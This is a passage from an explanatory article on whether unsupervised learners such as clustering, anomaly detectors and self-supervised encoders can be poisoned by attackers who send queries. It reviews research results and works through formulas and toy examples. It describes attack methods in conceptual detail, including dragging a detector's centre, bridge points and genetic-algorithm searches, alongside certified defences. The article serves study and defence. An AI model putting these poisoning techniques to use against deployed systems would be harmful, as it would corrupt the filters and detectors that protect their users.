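# Can unsupervised learning be poisoned through repeated adversarial queries?

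## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds to or alters the data a machine-learning system learns from, so that the resulting model errs in ways that suit the attacker. Most research on poisoning concerns systems that learn from labelled examples, such as photographs that people have marked as cats or dogs. Many other systems learn without labels. Security firms group malware by similarity, network operators flag unusual-looking traffic, and developers of large language models begin by training on huge quantities of plain text. One claim about such systems is that an attacker who can only send them inputs, however many times, cannot poison them, or will at least be far less successful than against a system that learns from labels.

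Whether that is true depends a good deal on what the words mean, and researchers use several of them loosely.

### Learning with and without labels

A mail provider that wants to keep bulk advertising out of its customers' inboxes could use supervised or unsupervised learning. In supervised learning, people label past messages as wanted or junk, and the provider trains a model to reproduce those labels. In unsupervised learning, the provider searches unlabeled messages for groups that are similar (clustering) or for messages unlike the usual traffic (anomaly detection), and uses the results to filter mail.

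Semi-supervised learning lies between the two, since a few messages are marked and most are not. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) describes the usual modern method, in which the model predicts labels for the unmarked examples and then trains on those predictions. Self-supervised learning is a form of unsupervised learning in which the training target comes from the data itself. For example, the provider could hide a word in each message and train a model to predict it. A common method for images is contrastive learning, which makes two altered versions of one picture, such as by cropping or recolouring it, and trains a model to represent both in nearly the same way. A model that turns an input into such a representation, which is a list of numbers, is called an encoder. Other systems, often supervised ones, then build on it.

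Suppose the clustering version of the mail filter counts only the links in each message, and that its six training messages contain 0, 1, 2, 9, 10 and 11 links. They fall into two groups with averages of 1 and 10. A new message joins the group whose average is nearer, so the border lies halfway, at 5.5 links. Messages below the border go to the inbox and the rest go to a bulk folder. Every night the provider adds the day's messages to their groups and recalculates both averages. An advertiser wants a message with seven links to reach the inbox.

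### Poisoning, evasion and the attacker's goals

The advertiser could delete two of the links. The message would then get through with five, and the filter would not change. Changing an input so that a model errs on it is called evasion.

Poisoning changes the filter. On the first day, the advertiser sends two harmless messages with five links each. Both join the inbox group, raising its average from 1 to 2.6 and moving the border to 6.3. On the second day, the advertiser sends four messages with six links each, which raise the average to 4.1 and the border to just over 7. The seven-link advertisement now arrives unaltered, as does anyone else's seven-link advertisement. The poison rate, the share of the training data that the attacker controls, is one half here because the example is tiny. Researchers usually allow far less. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor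 Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, let the attacker control at most 1% of the training data.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. An availability attack, called "indiscriminate" in the survey, lowers overall performance, possibly until the provider switches the filter off. A targeted attack causes wrong results on chosen inputs, such as one competitor's invoices. In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally except on inputs that contain a trigger, such as an odd phrase in the footer. The attacker must first plant the trigger in the training data and later include it in the message meant to get past the filter.

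Those definitions assume a right answer from which the attacker pushes the model away, so the attacker's goals need restating when there are no labels. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on neural networks that learn to group images. The attacker merges unrelated samples into one cluster, shifts samples containing the trigger towards a chosen cluster, or breaks up the cluster structure. All of these are recognisable as damage, but none is a misclassification in the ordinary sense, so success rates for attacks on clustering are awkward to compare with those for attacks on classifiers.

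### What the attacker knows

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing but may be able to send queries and see the results. Grey-box attackers cover the wide range in between. They might know the model's design but not its parameters, or hold data resembling the training data. They can often build an imitation of the target, called a surrogate model, and use it to design the attack.

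Other authors define "black-box" differently. Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019), in *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, use the term for their attack, as do Li and colleagues and, for one of their two settings, Zhou and colleagues. The attackers in these papers have rather different knowledge or access.

| Use of "black-box" | What the attacker lacks | What the attacker has |
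|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | Nearly all knowledge of the system | Perhaps the ability to send queries |
| Chhabra and colleagues | The identity of the clustering algorithm | The whole dataset, the clusters, and an approximate version of the distance measure |
| Li and colleagues | The models and the way the victim trains them | A small set of images from the target class, and a small share of the training data |
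| Zhou and colleagues | Direct access to the victim's model | Similar data for training a surrogate, and a small share of the training data |

Only NIST's definition of "black-box" describes the attacker in the claim, who has only a connection to the system. A paper with the term in its abstract may therefore contain little about this kind of attacker.

### Two uses of a query

A query is an input that someone sends to a system, and an attacker can use one for two quite separate purposes.

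The advertiser might open an account with the provider, send it messages with four, five and six links, and note which of them reach the inbox. From these probing queries, the advertiser learns that the border lies between five and six links, which helps in designing poison. But if the provider trains its filter on some other collection of mail, the advertiser still has to get the poison into that collection by another route.

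The six messages that moved the border were ingested queries, and they poisoned the system because it learned from them. This provider learns from all its mail, so the test messages would also have moved the averages a little, which means a single query can both test the system and poison it.

Much confusion about the claim comes from failing to distinguish querying a model from training it on those queries. If a model's weights are frozen, meaning that nobody updates them after training, queries alone cannot poison it, however many there are. "Weights" here includes anything the system keeps from its data, such as a cluster average or an alarm threshold. This is true of models trained with or without labels, so the failure of queries to corrupt a frozen unsupervised model is no evidence about unsupervised learning. Freezing a model also doesn't protect its next version if the owner stores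 the queries and trains that version on them.

Labels matter indirectly, because user inputs normally arrive without them. A system that learns from its own traffic is therefore often one that doesn't need labels. A clear example is test-time adaptation, in which a deployed model updates itself on the unlabelled inputs it receives. A supervised system needs a person or another program to label the traffic first. If anything, this suggests that ingested queries are a more natural way to attack learners that don't use labels.

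Vassilev and colleagues treat the matter similarly, in different terms. They list query access as an attacker capability and associate it with black-box evasion, attacks on privacy, and inputs that make a model waste time and energy. They associate data poisoning with control over training data. An ingested query gives an attacker a little of that control, so it belongs under data poisoning in their scheme. They hold that data poisoning applies to every kind of learning, and their unsupervised cases include attacks on anomaly detectors and on the clustering of malware by behaviour. They also consider poisoning difficult in practice, because the attacker needs some control over training. In the real incidents they document, the attackers relied on operators continuing to update their models.

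### Two claims in one

"Cannot be poisoned" and "is much harder to poison" call for different evidence.

One working attack refutes the first claim if the system learns from unlabelled inputs, the attacker has access only through queries, and the model itself changes. An attack by someone who has a copy of the training set or edits the stored data directly does not settle the question. The toy filter already shows that a query-only attack is logically possible, but experiments are needed to show whether one works on filters that people would actually deploy.

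The second claim is comparative, so the comparison has to be fair. Both learners should have the same data and face an attacker with the same goal, knowledge, poison rate and number of queries. Each should also face an attack designed for it, because poison built around class labels may do nothing to a learner that never sees a label. That failure would show only that the attack was unsuited to the learner.

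Control over labels is the condition most likely to spoil the comparison. A supervised version of the mail filter could use the same arithmetic but let a mark of "wanted" or "junk" decide which average a message joins. If the advertiser can set the marks, perhaps by clicking "not junk" in their own accounts, two messages with ten links each raise the average of wanted mail to 4.6 and the border to 7.3. The same job took six messages without labels. If honest readers set the marks instead, and mark the advertiser's two five-link messages as junk, the junk average drops from 10 to 8 and the border falls to 4.5, which leaves the advertiser worse off than at the start. Supervised learning therefore looks weaker than clustering in the first case and stronger in the second, although its learning rule is the same in both.

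Poison rates are also hard to compare, because they can be shares of different datasets. Carlini needed to control 0.1% of the unlabelled data, and reports that comparable attacks on fully supervised learning need 1% of the labelled data when the attacker cannot change the labels. But 0.1% of a very large unlabelled dataset can be more examples than 1% of a small labelled one.

### Why the claim sounds plausible

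There are decent reasons to expect unsupervised learners, such as clustering algorithms, to be difficult targets. The most obvious is that they have no labels, so an attacker can't use label flipping, which means inserting training examples with wrong labels. Vassilev and colleagues describe label flipping as a simple strategy for a black-box attacker, although it may need a large share of the data.

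However, labelling also gives people a chance to catch poisoned data, like the honest readers in the mail example. Carlini observes that the natural defence, having people review the unlabelled data, would defeat the purpose of collecting data without labels. Zhou and colleagues likewise argue that training on large collections from open or weakly curated sources gives attackers more opportunity to poison the data.

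A further obstacle is that the attacker has no obvious measure of success to aim at. With a supervised target, the attacker can write down the task as two nested problems, which is how Cinà and colleagues formalise poisoning:

choose P to maximise E(V; θ\*), where θ\* is the θ that minimises T(D ∪ P; θ)

Here D is the clean training data, P the poison, and θ the model's parameters. In the inner problem, the victim trains the model on the mixture of D and P to minimize the training loss T. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses P to maximize the trained model's error E on V, a set of clean examples. Computing E requires correct labels for V.

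Chhabra and colleagues find that even defining an adversarial sample is not trivial in clustering. They use a measure from earlier work that needs no labels, so anyone who can see which samples are grouped together can calculate it. A table Y records the clusters, with a row for each sample, a column for each cluster, and a 1 for membership. The product YYᵀ then has a 1 wherever two samples share a cluster. The attacker wants a large difference between the products before and after the attack. In the mail example, which has six original messages and the seven-link advertisement, the attack separates the advertisement from three messages and joins it to the other three. Each pair appears twice in the product, so twelve entries change, and the size of the difference (the square root of the sum of squared changes) is √12, or about 3.5.

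The attacker still has to find a way to increase such a number. Attacks on neural networks usually follow a gradient, which shows how a slight change to the input would alter the result. Cluster membership doesn't provide such a gradient, because adding a fraction of a link to a message normally changes nothing until, at some point, a message moves from one group to the other. Chhabra and colleagues therefore use a search method that works without gradients, and others have used a genetic algorithm, which creates better candidates from the best so far. Both are slower because every candidate requires a fresh run of the clustering. An attacker who has to obtain each run from somebody else's system therefore needs more queries and faces a greater risk of discovery.

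This difficulty is real but specific to clustering. Self-supervised neural networks train by following the gradient of a loss that anyone can compute from unlabelled data, so an attacker with a surrogate network can follow the gradient too.

### Who makes the claim

No paper in the research literature seems to state the full claim that repeated adversarial queries can poison unsupervised learning. The closest statements each cover part of it.

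Li and colleagues report that earlier research found self-supervised learning more resistant to adversarial manipulation than supervised learning, because the lack of labels makes a model's predictions harder to manipulate. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, are an early source for the idea that self-supervised training can serve as a defence. They found that it helped against adversarial examples, which are a form of evasion, and against wrong labels and ordinary corruption of inputs. Neither work credits self-supervised learning with resistance to poisoning by queries. Li and colleagues investigated whether the advantage extends to backdoors and concluded that self-supervised and supervised learning are comparably vulnerable. Chhabra and colleagues come close to a claim of resistance when they call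 a black-box attack on clustering even more challenging than an attack by someone who knows the algorithm, but they then present a black-box attack that works for an attacker who has the data.

The best support for a weaker version of the claim comes from *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Mohus and Li, 2023), a systematic review of 86 papers. Mohus and Li conclude that most attacks on clustering require a good deal of knowledge, since attackers struggle without the system's training samples. They also found that every kind of attack they reviewed performs noticeably better when the attacker knows more.

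The evidence on clustering is thin, though, with only ten papers, three of which share a first author. Five contain white-box attacks, five contain grey-box attacks and one contains a black-box attack. Two of these papers contain both white-box and grey-box attacks, and the tenth paper, on privacy, is not included in these counts. The counts reflect what researchers chose to study, so the shortage of black-box papers could mean that such attacks fail or that few people had tried them by August 2022, when the search ended.

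The sorting is also open to dispute. Mohus and Li list the genetic-algorithm attack as grey-box, but Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2020) call it black-box in their title, *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering*. Mohus and Li treat knowledge of which samples land in which cluster as grey-box, though an attacker can get that knowledge by sending queries. Moving this one paper would double the number of papers in the black-box column.

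In Mohus and Li's single black-box case, the attacker slowly drags a cluster towards a chosen point and needs no information about the model. They file it under evasion because the aim is to hide particular samples. But the cluster moves, so it is poisoning by ingested queries, essentially what the advertiser did to the mail filter. The attack that depended least on knowledge of the model was therefore the one in which the system learned from what the attacker sent. Elsewhere in the review, in a handful of papers on classifiers that use unlabelled data, black-box poisoning did only marginally worse than white-box. Mohus and Li think poisoning applies to "seemingly, any" unsupervised learning.

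Their review includes no supervised systems for comparison, so it cannot show that labels make the difference. Cinà and colleagues found that the great majority of the poisoning literature dealt with supervised image classifiers. They divide black-box attacks into transfer attacks, which the attacker designs on a surrogate, and query attacks, which the attacker refines by watching the target's responses. Most black-box poisoning up to 2022 used transfer attacks. Poisoning through queries alone was uncommon even where there were labels to exploit, so the claim compares unsupervised learning with a supervised record that was itself rather sparse.

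## Theory: how far bad data can move an unsupervised learner

The mail filter case shows that an attacker can poison a learner that uses no labels by sending queries that it learns from. It doesn't show how much poison an attacker needs in general, or whether there is a limit to how far any number of queries can move some learners. Statisticians studied a similar problem, the effect of stray data on an estimate, decades before data poisoning became a research field.

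The basic measure of robustness is the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from where it was. Coretto and Hennig's *Consistency, breakdown robustness, and algorithms for robust improper maximum likelihood clustering* (2013) defines it for added data as r/(n + r), where r is the smallest number of extra points that can do this to a dataset of n points. An ordinary average has a breakdown point of 1/(n + 1), because a single point can move it any distance if that point is far enough away. The median has a breakdown point of about one half.

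### One distant point and k-means

The mail filter used a form of k-means, probably the best-known clustering method. The user chooses a number of clusters, k, and the algorithm looks for the k centres that minimise the sum of the squared distances from each point to its nearest centre.

With k = 2, the best k-means centres for the points 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12 are 1 and 11, and the sum of squared distances from the points to their centres is 4. Suppose an attacker adds one point at 100. If the two groups stay separate, the new point joins the upper one, moving its centre to 33.25 and raising the sum to about 5,945. If the new point has its own cluster, the other six share a centre at 6 and the sum is only 154, so k-means merges the two real groups. More generally, García-Escudero, Gordaliza and colleagues write in *Robustness and Outliers* that when k is fixed, a sufficiently extreme outlier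 forms its own cluster and at least two of the original clusters merge.

Any point above about 25 has the same effect as the one at 100. Using plain distances instead of squared ones, as k-medians does, raises that threshold to 37, which fits García-Escudero and colleagues' view that medians offer only modest protection here.

Trimmed k-means works better. It leaves out a fixed share of the points, chosen to minimise the total squared distance from the remaining points to their cluster centres. If it can drop one of the seven points, it drops the 100 and recovers the original clusters, with a total squared distance of 4. In practice, the algorithm starts from random centres, keeps the required number of points closest to them, recalculates the centres from those points, and repeats until nothing changes. It does this from several starting positions and keeps the result with the smallest total.

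An attacker who knows the trimming level can send more points than it covers. If the provider trims one point, two points at 100 would form their own cluster, the algorithm would trim an honest message at 0 or 12, and the remaining five would merge. In *A robust method for cluster analysis*, Gallegos and Ritter show more generally that, even with trimming, the worst-case breakdown value for the cluster means tends to zero as the dataset grows. They get a better value only by restricting attention to well-separated data.

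Poison can also lie close to the genuine data. García-Escudero and colleagues warn about "bridge points", which lie between clusters and look normal on each measurement taken alone, so standard outlier checks miss them. The advertiser's messages with five and six links were bridge points.

### Which clusters survive

Breakdown points are not well suited to clustering. In the example, the merged centre stays finite, at 6, but the clustering is ruined. With k = 3, the third centre would follow the outlier to any distance while both real groups stayed intact. Hennig's *Breakdown points for maximum likelihood estimators of location-scale mixtures* notes that neither kind of failure implies the other. The classical definition also assumes a fixed number of parameters. Hennig's *Some issues in robust clustering* (2023) points out that it therefore does not apply when the algorithm chooses the number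 of clusters itself.

Hennig (2008), in *Dissolution point and isolation robustness*, looks at membership instead. A cluster dissolves if adding points leaves no cluster in the new result that is similar enough to it. One way to score similarity is to double the number of shared points and divide by the sum of the two clusters' sizes, with a score of 2/3 or less meaning the cluster has dissolved. In the example, the group 0, 1, 2 shares three points with a merged cluster of six, which gives 6/9, or 2/3, so both groups have dissolved. Hennig concludes that robustness depends on the individual cluster as well as the method, since some clusters in a dataset may dissolve while others survive. There is therefore no general answer to whether clustering resists poisoning.

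Ackerman, Ben-David and colleagues (2013), in *Clustering Oligarchies*, asked which methods a small group of points can overturn, and obtained sharp differences by limiting how far away those points may lie. Without that limit, a single outlier can defeat every standard method they studied. With it, k-means, k-medians and the related k-medoids resist small groups if the original data are well clustered. For k-means, their theorem is

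δ ≤ (8/α²)(1 + 4m/(Ns²)) + 2kβ²

Here δ is the share of pairs of original points that were in the same cluster and are now in different ones, or the reverse. N is the number of original points and m the number added. Distances between clusters exceed α times the distances within them, s is the diameter of the widest cluster as a fraction of the permitted space, and β is the largest cluster's share of the data. Better separation and fewer added points both tighten the bound. The last term is a weakness, however. It is 0.1 with 20 equal clusters, so the theorem always allows for changes to a tenth of all pairs, and it rises to 1 with two equal clusters, where the theorem guarantees nothing.

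Linkage methods, which build clusters by repeatedly joining the closest groups, have no comparable protection. Ackerman and colleagues prove that as few as k − 1 added points can overturn the original clusters, however well separated they are. The attacker places those points so far from the real data, and from each other, that all the real data end up in one cluster. In the small example, if the attacker adds a point at 25, average linkage, which compares groups by the average distance between their members, gives that point its own cluster and merges the rest. The objective that k-means minimizes is 154 if the original groups merge and 151 if they stay apart, so k-means keeps them apart.

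According to *When is Clustering Perturbation Robust?* (2016), no reasonable clustering algorithm is perfectly robust even to small changes in the data, but this sensitivity is unavoidable only when the original data have no clear clusters.

### Dragging the centre of an anomaly detector

All these results concern clustering a dataset once. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) analysed a simple system that keeps learning from its queries. They came closer than anyone else in the literature to proving that repeated queries cannot poison an unsupervised learner, but under other assumptions they proved that repeated queries can.

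The detector stores the average of its training points, called the centre. It accepts any input within a fixed radius r of the centre, raises an alarm for anything else, and updates the centre after each accepted input. Biometric systems that update a stored template after each accepted scan work similarly. The attacker has a malicious input that lies outside the radius and wants to move the centre towards it until the detector accepts it. The attacker cannot change stored data and can only send more, so the poison consists entirely of queries that the detector has accepted and learned from.

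Kloft and Laskov assume, however, that the attacker knows the algorithm and the exact position of the centre at all times. They argue that someone who eavesdrops on the same traffic can calculate nearly the same average. Their limits also apply to attackers who know less, but their successful attacks are weaker evidence about an attacker who can only send queries.

The best poison lies on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the malicious input. Suppose the region has radius r and its centre is the average of 1,000 points. If the detector keeps all its data, the first poison point moves the centre by about r/1,000, and each later one moves it slightly less because the average covers more points. Moving the centre by D radii takes at least n(eᴰ − 1) poison points, where n is the starting number of points. With n = 1,000, moving it by three radii takes at least 19,086.

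A detector that keeps every point cannot adapt to legitimate changes in traffic, so operators may prefer a fixed window. If the detector makes room for each new point by subtracting one copy of the current average, every poison point moves the centre by the full r/1,000, and 3,000 are enough. Discarding a random point gives the same result on average, and Kloft and Laskov consider discarding the oldest no safer. They also simulated discarding the point most similar to the new one, which might preserve variety. The centre still moved in proportion to the number of poison points, and in data with many dimensions it moved faster than under simple averaging.

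So far the attacker has been the only one sending data. Now suppose that honest traffic continues and the attacker supplies a share v of it all. Each poison point pushes the centre forward by r/n. Each honest point, on average, pulls it back by 1/n of the distance it has already moved. When the centre has moved D radii, the two effects cancel if v = (1 − v)D, so the expected shift levels off at

D = v/(1 − v)

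When the attacker sends 5% of arrivals, the limit is about 0.053r. With a window of 1,000, the centre gets within 1% of that limit after 5,000 arrivals, about 250 of them from the attacker. Continuing for a year at the same share would not move the centre past the limit on average.

| Shift wanted | Poison points, all data kept | Poison points, window of 1,000 | Share needed if honest traffic continues |
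|---|---|---|---|
| 0.058r | 60 | 58 | 5.5% |
| 0.179r | 197 | 179 | 15.2% |
| r | 1,719 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 3r | 19,086 | 3,000 | 75% |

The limit depends on several further assumptions:

- Every arrival has the same probability v of being poison.
- Honest points are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, centred on the starting position and lying entirely within r of it.
- The detector uses the averaging rule with a fixed window.
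- It continues to accept every honest point, even those that the moving centre has left outside the radius.

Kloft and Laskov call the last of these assumptions artificial, and it matters a good deal, because honest points that the detector rejects no longer pull the centre back. In their main theorem, they replace it with the assumptions that the honest data are symmetrical around the starting centre, and that the operator restores a clean centre and suspends learning if the false alarm rate exceeds some level α. The limit then becomes (v + α(1 − v))/((1 − v)(1 − α)). With v at 5% and α at 0.5%, this is 0.058r, only slightly worse than before.

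Even so, the limit doesn't prove that repeated queries are harmless, because it holds for a fixed share of traffic, and an attacker who sends queries faster has a larger share. If honest users send 950 requests a day, 50 queries a day amount to 5%, but 2,850 amount to 75%, enough for a shift of 3r. An operator therefore needs to cap the attacker's share, for example with rate limits that the attacker can't avoid by opening more accounts. The limit is also an average, so the actual shift can exceed it. For a window of 1,000 and a share of 5%, Kloft and Laskov's bound on the variance allows a standard deviation of up to about 0.024r. A malicious input that needs a shift of 0.1r might occasionally get through by luck, but one that needs 3r almost certainly wouldn't.

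### The same detector on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on 2,950 ordinary web requests recorded at a German research institute and on 69 attacks of 20 types that they generated with a standard penetration-testing tool. They represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained.

In the first experiment, the attacker controlled all the traffic and the detector had 250 training points. All 20 attacks succeeded, and each needed a number of poison points equal to at most 35% of the original training set. This is far fewer than the 3r example would suggest, because the real attacks lay just outside the accepted region. In a later experiment with 1,000 training points, the typical distance from the boundary ranged from 0.058r to 0.179r, depending on the type of attack. At these distances, keeping all the data hardly helps, as the first two rows of the table show.

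Kloft and Laskov put those distances into the formula and calculated that an attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. They then simulated one attack, on Microsoft's web server software, for which the formula predicted 15.2%. The attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. The prediction was close, but this was one attack tested on a small sample of traffic from a single site. They think a share of 5 to 20% would be hard to obtain on a busy site, but on a quiet one it might be only a few hundred requests a day.

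### Thresholds in supervised learning

Supervised learners can have similar limits. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked how much poison it takes to make a learner arrive at one particular bad model. When training has finished, the gradients of the loss over all the training examples average out to zero. The attacker therefore needs poison whose gradients exactly cancel those of the clean data at the bad model:

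g(clean) + ε g(poison) = 0

Here g is an average gradient and ε is the number of poison points divided by the number of clean ones, so ε = 1 means half the training data are poison. If a single example can have an unlimited gradient, a tiny ε is enough. Lu and colleagues show that this holds for least-squares regression, a supervised method, when the attacker may choose any inputs and target values. Logistic regression, a standard classifier, limits how large one example's gradient can be in the direction that matters, so for many bad models there is a threshold for ε below which no poison can produce the model.

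The same condition applies to an average, the model that minimises squared distance. If the attacker can place points anywhere, one point is enough to move the average any distance. If every poison point must lie within a radius r of the final centre, moving the centre by D radii requires ε ≥ D, or a poison share of at least D/(1 + D). This is exactly Kloft and Laskov's limit. In both settings, the threshold depends on how strongly one example can pull the model, not on labels.

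Poison can do substantial damage even when there is too little of it to reproduce a particular bad model. Lu and colleagues created bad models by altering the parameters directly, then designed poison to reproduce them. For ResNet-18, a standard image network, the altered model was 21.7 percentage points less accurate than the original, and the estimated threshold for reproducing it was ε = 1.29, which means more poison than clean data. At ε = 0.03, the poison already reduced accuracy by 13.7 points. For neural networks, meeting the threshold is necessary but not sufficient to reproduce the model. The 1.29 estimate comes from a formula for two classes, which Lu and colleagues found more predictive, but the threshold they can prove for ten classes is about a quarter of that. Their attacker also knew the network and its clean training data.

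### Attackers who watch and adapt

An attacker who sees each update to a model can use it to choose the next poison point. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2020) treats this as an optimal control problem in which the attacker steers the victim's model. At each step the attacker sees the current model and the next data point, and may alter that point before the victim learns from it. The attacker tries to keep both the alterations and the distance between the victim's model and the target model small, by minimising a combined penalty summed over time, with later steps counting for less.

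Zhang and colleagues' attacker doesn't know what data will come next, so it estimates the distribution from past data, plans many steps ahead, makes only the first planned alteration, and then plans again. A second version trains a policy in advance with reinforcement learning.

They tested the planner and the trained policy on an online form of k-means and on logistic regression. In the simplest clustering test, the data came from two overlapping groups centred on −1 and +1, the model's centres started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to move them to −3 and +3. Over 500 steps, the attacker's total loss (lower is better for the attacker) was 3,643 with no attack and 3,372 for a greedy attacker who considered only the current step. It was 1,265 for the planner, 1,267 for the trained policy and 1,256 for an attacker who knew all the future data. The successful attackers made large alterations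 early on to move the centres and small ones afterwards to hold them there. On five real clustering datasets, the planner again matched the attacker who knew the future data.

These are strong results against an unsupervised learner, but the attacker had unusual powers. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker alter every data point on its way to the victim, whereas someone sending queries can only add points to everyone else's. Their attacker also sees the model. In the preliminary version, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) write that the reinforcement-learning attack also suits a black-box attacker, because it does not require a formula for the victim's update rule. The experiments do not test this, because the attacker trained the policy on a simulation of the victim and the policy takes the victim's current model as input.

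Zhang and colleagues also prove that not knowing future data hurts the attacker little once the estimate of the data distribution is good enough. Like the convergence proof for the genetic-algorithm attack on clustering, this result concerns how well the attacker searches and does not limit the damage. The guarantee is also loose. With their discount factor of 0.99, the bound on the extra cost is smaller than the largest possible total cost only if the estimated distribution differs from the true one by less than about 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 2.

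### Certificates against adaptive poisoning

Defenders want the reverse, a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker does. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, provide what they believe is the first general method for calculating one against attackers who adapt during training. At each step the learner receives a poison point with probability ε and an honest point otherwise. The attacker sees everything that has happened so far and may choose any point from a permitted set. For any function λ of the model, the long-run average damage is at most

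the largest value, over all models θ and permitted poison points, of L(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ)

where L is the damage at the current model, θ′ is the model after the next update, and E is the average over chance. The reason is that each step's λ(θ′) is the next step's λ(θ), so over a long run these terms cancel and only the damage remains. Any λ gives a valid bound, and the skill lies in finding one that gives a tight bound and is feasible to compute.

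Bose and colleagues do this for an online average, which is unsupervised, and for linear classifiers, which are supervised. For the average, they require poisoned points to lie within a fixed distance R of the true mean.

If the attacker always sends a point at distance R from the true mean and supplies 5% of the data, the expected estimate settles 0.05R from the true mean. Kloft and Laskov's figure is slightly higher because their accepted region moves with the centre, while the region here is fixed. A fixed region is safer, but drawing one requires knowing the true mean, which is the quantity being estimated. Bose and colleagues deal with this by tuning the defence on similar datasets so that it works well on average across them.

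Their defence for the average adds shaped random noise to each update. They tuned it on 10 artificial 20-dimensional datasets and tested it on 50 others, where its errors under attack were substantially smaller than those of an undefended learner. For the classifiers, they poisoned 1% to 5% of the data in two-class image tasks, and the damage from the attacks they tried always stayed below the certified limit.

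ServiceNow's *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, a post about this research for general readers, describes the framework as useful for fraud detection, image recognition and the reward models for training language models. The paper's reward model is a linear model on top of a fixed language model, and the paper leaves deep learning to future work.

### From simple learners to deep networks

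Some of this theory carries over to systems that contain a deep network. Kloft and Laskov's proofs allow the detector to measure distance between transformed inputs, as long as the transformation is fixed. They therefore cover a detector that averages the outputs of a frozen encoder, if the other assumptions hold. Against such a detector, the attacker must also find real inputs that the encoder maps to the points the attack requires.

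If the encoder itself learns from the queries, the proofs no longer apply. Poison can then change the distances themselves, so there is no fixed radius or direction to measure a shift against. The centroid detector's limit of v/(1 − v) also depends on every honest point pulling against the poison. Honest data may never contain a backdoor's trigger, so it may exert little or no pull against the backdoor. A small share of poison could then have a lasting effect, and the share might not be the right quantity to measure.

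Limiting the influence of each example is also less useful in a deep network. Developers often cap the size of each training update, which resembles the detector's radius. But a small change to a network's parameters can greatly change its output on a few chosen inputs, whereas a small shift of the detector's centre changes its decisions only near the boundary. The guarantees for simple learners therefore give no assurance about a deep network that learns from its users, though the failures of simple learners are enough to show that learning without labels is not inherently safe.

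## Experiments on clustering services that an attacker can query

An attacker can also deliberately add the bridge points that García-Escudero and colleagues warn about. In *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (2013), Biggio, Pillai and colleagues used them to poison single-linkage clustering, which repeatedly joins the two groups whose closest members are nearest to each other. All the poison points lay within the range of the genuine data.

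Single linkage produces a tree of mergers, and cutting the tree at some height gives the clusters. The attacker in these experiments knows the data, the features, the algorithm and its settings. A new point in the gap between two clusters bridges them. Only a lower cut can then separate them, and that breaks other clusters into pieces.

Biggio and colleagues added 25 poison points to 475 malware samples, each described by features of its web traffic. The best version of the attack split the worst-hit cluster across 2.8 clusters on average, whereas randomly placed points split nothing. In a collection of handwritten digits, 1% poison split one cluster across 34. These figures may understate the damage, because the algorithm was unrealistically allowed to choose whichever cut came closest to the original clusters.

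Anyone can get malware into such a collection by sending it to a honeypot, a deliberately vulnerable machine that researchers use to gather samples. Finding the gaps is harder because the attacker needs the rest of the data or a good substitute.

### An attack guided by the clusters alone

In *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering*, Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo assume an attacker who doesn't know the service's clustering algorithm but can submit a dataset and see which samples share a cluster.

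The attacker does have the dataset itself, as a table X with a row for each sample and a column for each feature. The attacker may alter certain rows, changing each entry by less than a limit δ. If ε is the table of changes and C(X) is the clustering of X, the attacker looks for the ε that minimises

similarity of C(X) and C(X + ε) + λ × (number of entries changed) × (largest change)

The first term is small when the clusters have changed a lot. The second penalizes conspicuous alterations and is weighted by λ, which is tiny in the main experiments. On the clothing images described below, the penalty is always less than 0.004, while the similarity runs from about 0 to 1, so the attacker gives up almost no damage to avoid notice.

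For similarity, Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo use adjusted mutual information, or AMI:

AMI = (M − E) / (max(H₁, H₂) − E)

M is the mutual information of the two clusterings, which measures how much a sample's cluster in one reveals about its cluster in the other. E is the value of M expected by chance. H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the two clusterings, which measure how uncertain a sample's cluster is. Identical clusterings have an AMI of 1, and clusterings that agree no more than expected by chance have an AMI of 0. The attack worked about equally well with the pairwise measure that Chhabra and colleagues use.

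The search is a genetic algorithm. It starts with one random table of changes and produces one new table, or candidate, in each generation:

1. The attacker picks an earlier candidate at random, favouring those with a lower objective.
2. With a probability of 0.85, the attacker crosses it with the latest candidate by swapping individual entries.
3. The attacker mutates the result. Each entry that the attacker may alter has a 5% chance of receiving random noise and a 0.1% chance of returning to zero.
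4. The attacker submits the altered dataset, sees the new clusters and calculates the objective.

The attacker keeps every candidate and uses the best one at the end. Ordinary genetic algorithms score a whole population in every generation, which would take far more queries. This one makes one query per generation, and the main experiments allow 110 queries.

The attack works with such a small budget partly because it restricts the direction of each change. The attacker estimates the centres of the victim cluster and the cluster they want the samples to join, then changes each feature only in the direction from the first centre to the second. The search only has to find which entries to change and by how much. Without this restriction, the search converged slowly and was more sensitive to its settings.

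### Why the convergence proof doesn't justify 110 queries

Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo prove that their search almost surely reaches the best possible table of changes eventually, because mutation has a nonzero chance of producing any permitted table and the search never discards its best candidate. Random guessing that keeps the best guess so far would have the same guarantee.

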